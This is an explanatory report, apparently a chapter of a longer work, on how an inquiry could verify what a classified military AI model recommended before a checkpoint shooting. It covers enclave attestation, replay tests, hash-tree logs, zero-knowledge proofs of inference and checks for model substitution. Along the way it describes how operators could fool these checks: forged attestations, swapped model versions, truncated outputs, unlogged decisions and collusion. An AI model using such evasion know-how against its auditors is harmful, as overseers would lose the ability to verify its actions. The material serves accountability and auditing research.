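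Intel is developing a partial answer to the question of location. According to the forum post, the work grew out of a 2024 Intel proposal that predates the attack. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard dated 23 July, describes a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. A customer could use it to check that an attested server belongs to the cloud company. In December 2025, AMD issued fixes for a different attack that needs physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* notes that this attack, too, was outside the protection AMD promises.

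Some attacks need no physical access. In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported on an attack called "Fabricked", which let a malicious host read and change the protected memory of AMD enclaves and forge their attestations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes what appears to be the same flaw, and AMD has released or scheduled fixes for it. An attestation includes the version of the chip's security software, so a tester can refuse to use a machine without the fixes.

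Mistakes in the software around an enclave can be just as damaging. The security firm Trail of Bits examined the enclaves that Meta built to process WhatsApp messages. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, including eight serious ones that might have let attackers bypass the system's privacy protections. An inquiry should have its own specialists examine an enclave before relying on it.

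### When the custodian owns the building

Intel's proposed ownership statement would reassure a bank that rents a server from a cloud company, but for the van inquiry it would only confirm that the machine belongs to the ministry. Ministry technicians could have spent months alone with the machine. If they had extracted its signing key, they could run any model and send the inquiry a valid-looking attestation.

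Moving the machine elsewhere transfers the risk to somebody else.

| Who holds the machine | Main risk to the inquiry | Main risk to the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry | Technicians forge the attestation or read the test questions | The released results reveal a secret |
| The inquiry | Few technical risks, but the ministry may refuse to take part | The inquiry's experts extract the weights |
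| A cloud company | The government puts pressure on the company | Company staff extract the weights |
| Both, under joint guard | Ministry staff get past the inquiry's guards | Inquiry staff get past the ministry's guards |

The forum post explains how a government could pressure a company. US authorities can issue national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer, and they issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The author also speculates that chip manufacturers keep the root keys for their processors and that a government could force them to hand these over. There is no public evidence that this has happened. But an enclave's security depends on the operator and the manufacturer not colluding, which is less safe to assume when the operator is a government with legal power over the manufacturer. A British ministry would have less influence over an American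 chip company than the Pentagon has.

Joint custody is probably the best option for a single investigation. The ministry could buy ten identical servers from ordinary stock and leave them boxed. On the day of the test, the inquiry would pick one at random, and guards from both sides would watch it from the moment someone opened the box. The test could take place in the ministry's secure room, so the weights would never leave the premises, and the ministry could destroy the server afterwards. This would leave very little time for anyone to tamper with the hardware unobserved, although servers tampered with before delivery could still compromise the test.

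The inquiry could also repeat the test on chips from two manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues point out that using several kinds of enclave makes the result harder to fake but lets a flaw in any one of them expose the secrets. That trade-off may suit this case, since both machines would be under guard in the ministry's building. Rounding differences between the chips might change a few individual answers, so the inquiry should compare how often each machine recommends firing.

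### Replaying the recommendation about the van

Suppose the ministry saved the model's weights, settings and random seed, and the full prompt from the night of the shooting. The inquiry's programmers cannot read the prompt because it is classified, so the ministry gives them a mock prompt with the same layout, including two retrieved intelligence reports and a camera image. The programmers use it to write instructions such as "delete the second report", which the enclave will apply to the real prompt.

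The ministry reads the program to make sure it cannot leak anything. The ministry loads the weights first, so that it cannot adjust them to suit the test. The inquiry then loads its own photographs of vans in daylight.

The program first runs the original prompt with the saved seed, and the model recommends opening fire, as it did that night. The program then runs 1,000 altered versions in five groups of 200, with a new random seed each time. Every version includes a trivial change, such as moving the clock by a few seconds. Four of the groups also include one important change.

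| Important change | Recommendations to fire, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 188 |
| First report deleted | 185 |
| Second report deleted | 14 |
| Second report dated eight months earlier | 184 |
| Night image replaced with a daylight one | 132 |

In the first group, where nothing important changed, the model recommended firing 94% of the time, so the original recommendation was not a fluke. Deleting the second report cut this to 7%, so the recommendation depended heavily on that report. The image mattered too, but less. Deleting the first report or making the second one look old had no clear effect, since chance could easily produce differences of three or four recommendations. The model apparently gave an eight-month-old report about as much weight as a fresh one, which is a design fault the ministry could correct.

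The inquiry has learned this without reading either report, and it could now seek a gist of the second or send a cleared member to read it. It should also check whether deleting text in itself affected the model's output, for example by replacing the second report with an unrelated one of the same length.

This would be affordable even with an old enclave. At the speed of the Cambridge prototype, 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 30 hours and cost about $12. A larger model would need better hardware.

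The replay cannot show that the second report was false. Someone has to investigate the report's source to establish that. The replay also cannot show whether the officer would have fired without the recommendation, or why training made the model rely so much on one report. The enclave processes only what the ministry loads, so if staff had edited the saved prompt after the shooting, the program would replay the edited version. An attestation cannot reveal a missing log entry either.

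### How the answers can leak secrets

An enclave hides the model and the data, but the results it releases can still reveal secrets. Suppose investigators could change the van's distance in the prompt and see each answer. They could then find the distance at which the system stops flagging a vehicle, which an enemy would like to know. If that distance is between zero and 1,024 metres, testing 512 metres rules out half the range. Each further test halves what remains, so ten tests are enough to find the distance to within a metre.

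The ministry therefore has good reason to refuse to release 1,000 separate yes-or-no answers, which could reveal up to 1,000 bits of information. Five totals between 0 and 200 could reveal at most about 38 bits. The program could also round the results to the nearest 10%, giving 90%, 90%, 10%, 90% and 70%. The inquiry could still see the effect of the second report, and an enemy would learn even less.

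Even if the amount of information is limited, a single bit could reveal whether a secret sensor covers the supply road, so the ministry also needs to review the kinds of change the inquiry wants to make. Rounding gives less protection if the inquiry can keep asking slightly different questions, so the two sides should agree on a total number of questions for the whole investigation. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not stop users from extracting information about a model through repeated prompts.

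The ministry should make all its objections before the test starts. If it could block the totals after reading them, it might cite security to hide an embarrassing result. It might also switch off the enclave halfway through and blame a power cut, since even without seeing the results it might guess from the type of test that they would be bad. The inquiry should insist on repeating any interrupted runs and publish how many there were.

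### A test today and the model that ran that night

The attestation from this test would show that an enclave loaded a file with a certain hash on the day of the test. That day came months after the shooting, and the ministry had installed a new version of the model nine days after the shooting. If staff had saved the wrong version, all 1,000 results would come from a model that played no part in the electrician's death.

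Getting the same recommendation is weak evidence that the inquiry has the right model, because the new version might also recommend firing on the same prompt. A failed replay would be more informative, because if the model didn't recommend firing in any of the 200 runs in which nothing important was changed, the inquiry would have good reason to suspect that the ministry had supplied the wrong weights, prompt or settings.

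The inquiry needs evidence from the time to link the tested file to the shooting. A commitment published before the incident would show which file the ministry had then, and a signed record like those in the Cambridge design would show whether that file produced the recommendation.

The ministry also owned the checkpoint's computer, so its technicians might have extracted the signing key and forged the record. The system could make such forgery harder by sending every signed record to a court registry within seconds. The ministry could still have forged records routinely, but it could not have waited to find out who was in the van before deciding what to record.

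## Cryptographic proof of what a secret model did

An enclave's signed record of the recommendation about the van would be only as trustworthy as the chip that signed it, and the ministry owned the chip. A cryptographic proof does not require trusting the hardware. The ministry would publish commitments to its model, inputs and decisions, and later prove mathematically that the model produced those decisions from those inputs. Anyone could check the proof, even though it came from the ministry's own computers. By November 2026 researchers could do this for a language model with 400 billion parameters without revealing its weights. But a proof covers only what the ministry committed to, so its value depends largely on what commitments the ministry made before the shooting.

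### A secret rule fixed in advance

Some government rules have to stay secret. If tax cheats knew which details trigger an audit, they would change those details. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) explain how an agency could keep such a rule secret and still show that it had fixed the rule in advance and applied it to everyone. They call this procedural regularity.

The agency makes three commitments: A to the rule, B to the information about one person, and C to the decision. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that applying the rule in A to the information in B gives the decision in C. The public can check the proof without seeing the rule, the information, or the decision. If the agency published A long before the decision, it could not have written the rule to catch a particular person.

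Kroll and colleagues' main example is the US visa lottery, which awards 50,000 permanent resident visas a year. The software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun a draw and get the same winners. Programming errors also led the State Department to announce wrong results at first in the 2012 lottery. Kroll and colleagues propose that the department commit to its code and to the applications, and let outsiders contribute to the random seed. The department would then prove that the committed code had picked the announced winners. Applicants could check this proof without learning who else had applied. An official could still add invented applicants and give their places to friends, which Kroll and colleagues admit is harder to rule out.

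In the van case, A would be the model and its settings, B the full prompt and the random seed, and C the recommendation to fire. The ministry would publish a commitment to A on the day of installation, and commitments to B and C within seconds of each decision. If a court later ordered the ministry to open the commitments and it had lost the key, the court could presume that the contents were unfavorable to the ministry. US courts can already do this when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence. A government that pleads secrecy might escape that penalty, but it would have less reason to refuse a zero-knowledge proof, which would not require it to open the commitments.

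### Secret orders on a public ledger

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a working version of this idea for electronic surveillance. A US judge can secretly order a technology company to give investigators a customer's data and forbid the company to tell the customer. Such orders are supposed to become public eventually, but courts often forget about them.

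The proposed system uses a public ledger, a list that participants can add to but nobody can edit. It works in three steps:

1. The judge posts a commitment to the order, with the date on which its secrecy expires.
2. The investigators post a commitment to their request, with a proof that it matches the order, for example that both name the same email address.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it handed over, with a proof that the order covered that data.

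In 2016, New York authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor for forging judges' signatures to keep spying on a love interest. Under this system, she would have needed a matching commitment from a real judge. If naming the judge might alert a suspect, investigators can instead prove that their request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders.

Even in 2018, each proof was only 287 bytes long, took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to create, and could be checked in about a third of a second at most. A related technique, secure multiparty computation, let 1,000 simulated courts add up their surveillance orders in under 20 seconds without showing one another their figures. MIT News described the system in August 2018 as a proof of concept and said the team was exploring a prototype with federal judges.

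Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness is that no technology can force people to record what they really did. Their design relies on the participants watching one another. A company that receives an unlogged request can report it to the judge. But if the investigators and the company collude, they can log nothing, and only a court that later sees the data as evidence might notice. The van case has the same weakness, since the ministry and the model's developer may both prefer that nobody finds a fault. A useful ledger would need a third participant with different interests, such as an allied headquarters that receives the same recommendations.

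The rule may also be secret, as military rules on the use of force often are. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) proposes records that nobody can back-date and that let the public verify that officials followed a secret law. A ministry could use something similar to show that it had not, after the shooting, changed the score required to recommend force.

### One million decisions under one hash

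Suppose the ministry's checkpoints log one million decisions in a year. It could publish a separate commitment to each, but a hash tree lets it publish a single value instead:

1. A program adds a secret random number to each log entry and hashes the result, which gives one million hashes.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 500,000.
3. It repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. Twenty rounds are enough, because 2 multiplied by itself 20 times is 1,048,576. Blank entries fill the spare places.
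4. The ministry publishes the root.

To prove that the entry about the van belongs to the log, the ministry shows an inspector that entry, its random number and 20 other hashes, one from each round. She hashes the entry with its random number, combines the result with each of the other hashes in turn, and compares the final hash with the published root. If anyone had changed even a comma in the entry since publication, the two would differ. In a log of only four entries, an inspector checking the third would need the hash of the fourth and the joint hash of the first two. Twenty standard hashes take up 640 bytes and reveal nothing about the other entries.

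The tree shows that the entry is unaltered but not that the approved model produced it. To test that, the inquiry can pick 300 entries at random after the ministry has published the root, and have cleared technicians replay them on the committed model. If another model produced 1% of the log, or 10,000 entries, each pick would have a 99% chance of missing them, and the chance that all 300 picks miss would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. If every replay matches its logged entry, the inquiry can therefore be 95% confident that another model produced less than 1% of the log.

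This calculation optimistically assumes that a replay always detects a mismatch, but two models will often agree that a vehicle is harmless. If the other model gave the same output as the approved one on half of its 10,000 entries, only 0.5% of the log would look wrong, and the chance of missing the substitution would rise to about 22%. Comparing the full text of each recommendation, instead of just "fire" or "hold", would make matching outputs rarer.

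The sample tests the log as a whole and would almost certainly miss the van, so the inquiry should request that entry directly.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the same technique within a single answer. The operator commits to the model's intermediate calculations by building a hash tree over them, and the checker inspects a few random paths through them. With Llama-2-7B, an older open model, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12, which is fast enough for routine use. However, each check reveals some of the model's weights, so a ministry could not allow many checks on a classified model.

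### Proving one answer without showing the model

A model computes its answer through billions of multiplications and additions. Someone with the weights could check the arithmetic by repeating all of it. A zero-knowledge proof makes it possible to check the arithmetic without the weights and with far less work.

The saving comes from testing many equations at once. Suppose the ministry has to show that two secret lists of a trillion numbers are identical. The checker chooses a random number *x* only after the ministry has committed to both lists. The ministry multiplies the second number in each list by *x*, the third by *x*², the fourth by *x*³ and so on, then adds up each list. Identical lists always give the same total. Different lists give the same total for fewer than a trillion values of *x*. If the checker chooses from 10³⁷ possible values, different lists have less than one chance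 in 10²⁵ of passing the test.

Real systems turn each step of the model's calculation into equations and test them in a similar way. Further proofs show that the totals come from the committed numbers. A program usually derives *x* from a hash of the commitments, so nobody has to question the ministry live. The ministry hides the weights by mixing random numbers into what it reveals, much as the warhead host hides a neutron count behind a secret starting count.

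The same method can prove the result of an audit. In 2024 Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues presented ZKAudit. The developer commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then request a calculation, such as a search of the data for copyrighted images, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it is correct. The team demonstrated ZKAudit on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems.

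An inquiry into the van shooting could ask how many of 1,000 test vehicles the committed model would recommend firing on. The ministry would publish the number and a proof that it is correct. Unlike with a test in an enclave, nobody would need to guard the machine, because the ministry could not produce a valid proof of a false number even if it tampered with its own computer.

### Proving times in 2025 and 2026

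*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists earlier proofs for decision trees and image-recognition networks. Language models are much larger, and until recently proofs about them were too slow for most purposes. *ZKTorch* (2025) could handle Llama-2-7B and every model in a standard industry benchmark for small devices. But *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that *ZKTorch* needed about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from Llama-2-7B.

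Two systems published in November 2026 are far faster. Anthropic announced FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a competing system and compares the two in detail. Solberg has a stake in the comparison, but he credits FlashProve with several advantages over his own system.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time | Hides the weights |
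|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B | One pass through the model | 388 seconds | Yes |
| ZKTorch (2025) | Llama-2-7B | One token | About 2,646 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | The next token after a 1,024-token text | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |

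The tests used different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable. FlashProve's model is also easier to prove than its size suggests, because each token uses only about 16 billion of the 400 billion parameters. The improvement in two years is still very large, though it depends on specialised software for graphics chips. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that another prover, running on ordinary processors, took 526 seconds to prove a 16-token text on GPT-2 Large, a tiny model by current standards.

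Proving still takes much more computation than running the model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own serving software. But a Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs only about 6.4 cents, so proving a million decisions of that length would cost about $64,000. The ministry could instead publish cheap commitments every day and create a proof only when somebody challenges a decision.

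Neither system yet fits the checkpoint. Sable reveals some information about the model in each proof, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose secret weights, so Sable suits open models. FlashProve hides the weights, but its commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design without that limit, but the design needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for Llama 4 Maverick.

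FlashProve also normally proves only that one token was the model's most likely choice. The checkpoint system chooses partly at random among likely outputs, and FlashProve does not check that choice. Sable checks it if the random seed is fixed in advance. Sable also proves that the answer stopped where it should have. With FlashProve, an operator could cut off the last sentence and still pass the check. If that sentence was "confidence low: confirm visually", the omission could matter a great deal to an inquiry.

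A less obvious problem is that both systems replace the original model with a version that calculates in whole numbers, because the proofs need exact arithmetic. On one set of texts, Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version differed from its original at 6.8% of positions on one set and 9.4% on another. The loss of quality can be small. Sable's versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals in standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. But an inquiry needs to establish what the checkpoint's software did. If the checkpoint ran the original model, a later proof would show only what the whole-number version would have recommended, so the ministry would have to install the whole-number version from the start.

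Finally, anyone who relies on the proofs has to trust the software that checks them. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's protocol correct in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but they tested the code that runs the protocol without proving it correct. An inquiry could reduce the risk of relying on a faulty checker by having its own programmers write a second one.

### When the same prompt gives different answers

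If the checkpoint ran an ordinary model, the inquiry has to rely on replay, and even a replay done honestly may not match the original because of the rounding differences that Baker and colleagues describe. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most likely token.

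The engineering fixes for rounding differences require the same hardware and software, but an investigator may have only a newer chip. Karvonen and colleagues therefore designed Token-DiFR, which measures whether a difference is small enough to come from rounding. Many systems choose each token by giving every candidate a score, adding random noise and taking the highest total. The random seed determines the noise, so a checker who knows the seed can reproduce it exactly.

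Suppose the ministry's log shows that the system chose "fire". On the inquiry's chip, "hold" gets a total of 8.16 and "fire" gets 8.15. The answers differ, but the gap is only 0.01, so rounding could easily explain the mismatch. If "hold" got 11 and "fire" got 5 instead, the inquiry should suspect a different model, prompt or setting.

One gap proves little, so the method averages over many tokens. In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the average gap almost perfectly separated the proper model from a copy compressed to 4-bit numbers. A companion method, Activation-DiFR, needed only two tokens, but the operator must save short fingerprints of the model's internal activity while the model runs. These fingerprints cannot show that the model wrote the text, because an operator could write any text, feed it through the proper model and save genuine fingerprints.

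Mixing hardware made detection harder. When the researchers accepted honest runs of one model from two generations of Nvidia chips, Token-DiFR still detected large changes but did not reliably detect a small increase in the randomness setting. An inquiry should first replay known, undisputed decisions on its own chip to learn how much honest runs differ.

Token-DiFR requires nothing extra from the operator, and checking is quicker than generating because the model can process the whole text at once. But the checker needs the weights, so the check would have to run in an enclave or be done by cleared staff. The recommendation about the van might also be only 30 tokens long. The inquiry could pool it with other recommendations from that night, but it would then be testing which model ran during the shift, and a brief switch to another model might go unnoticed.

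### Proofs about training data

A proof of the model's output cannot show whether nearly every white van in its training data belonged to an attacker. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to check what data a model was trained on. The developer gives a checker the training data in order, the code, the random seed, and copies of the weights saved at intervals. The checker can rerun short stretches of the training and see whether the resulting weights match the saved copies.

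The checker also tests whether each saved copy of the model does unusually well on the data it has just processed. It should, because a model briefly remembers recent training examples better than others. If the developer invented part of the data afterwards, this pattern will be missing. The method caught all the attacks known from earlier research on proofs of training. But the checker has to see the data, which requires a clearance in a classified programme. A few poisoned examples among billions might also hardly affect either test.

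Zero-knowledge proofs could keep the data secret, but they are still far too slow to cover a large training run. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports times for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the largest would take roughly half an hour, and proving a challenge of 512 tokens took 131 seconds. At that rate, a single prover would need about 8,000 years to cover one trillion tokens, and large models train on trillions. Checkers will therefore have to rely on samples for now.

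A sample could help an inquiry investigate a broad pattern. The ministry could put its training images in a hash tree, and the inquiry could ask staff with security clearance to look at 300 random pictures of white vans. If 290 were labelled "attacker", the inquiry would have a strong lead. It would still need evidence that the model was trained on those pictures and that the labels were wrong.

### What a valid proof can miss

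Suppose the ministry published no commitment before the shooting. It could commit to a file afterwards and prove that this file recommends firing, but it might have searched its archive for the version whose behaviour suited it best. Kroll and colleagues warn that their tools must be designed into a system and cannot fix it later. The inquiry would have to find copies that had left the ministry's control before that night, such as the developer's delivery records or an off-site backup. A checkpoint computer that had missed the update nine days after the shooting would be even better. If an allied headquarters had received that month's recommendations, and the prompts and seeds survived, the inquiry could also rerun the prompts with those seeds on each candidate version and use Token-DiFR to see which version matched the recommendations.

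A hash tree is no better than numbered entries at revealing an event that nobody logged, such as an earlier checkpoint rating the van harmless. The inquiry could look for traces outside the log, including camera recordings, radio traffic and the memory of the officer who waved the van through. Engineers could also make omissions harder by having the screen show a recommendation only after an outside registry confirms receiving its commitment. Officers would reasonably object that a lost connection might leave them without warnings during an attack. The ministry would probably insist on an offline mode, and an inquiry would have to look closely at any decision made offline.

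Cryptography does little to solve the problem of false input. At Minab, a proof might have shown that Maven correctly processed a database entry that labelled a school as a military building. In the van case, commitment B would preserve a false intelligence report unchanged. Investigators would have to trace the report to its source, compare it with other intelligence from that week and ask who had approved it. Cameras that sign each image as they take it would protect against later editing, but somebody could still attach the wrong description to a genuine picture.

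The remaining failure is a model that kills someone while doing exactly what its developers built it to do. The Patriot software that labelled a British Tornado as a missile seems to have applied its criteria as written. Kroll and colleagues accept that applying a rule consistently does not make it a good rule. Kim (2017) goes further in her reply to them, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, arguing that bias often comes from social processes outside the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory results.

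Proofs can still help expose a harmful rule. Kroll and colleagues suggest proving that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. The ministry could likewise prove what the model would have recommended if the van had been blue. Records of false alarms at other checkpoints would show how often the same rule had endangered innocent drivers. To find out why the ministry accepted that risk, the inquiry would need the test reports, the document that set the score at which the model would recommend force, and the testimony of whoever signed it.
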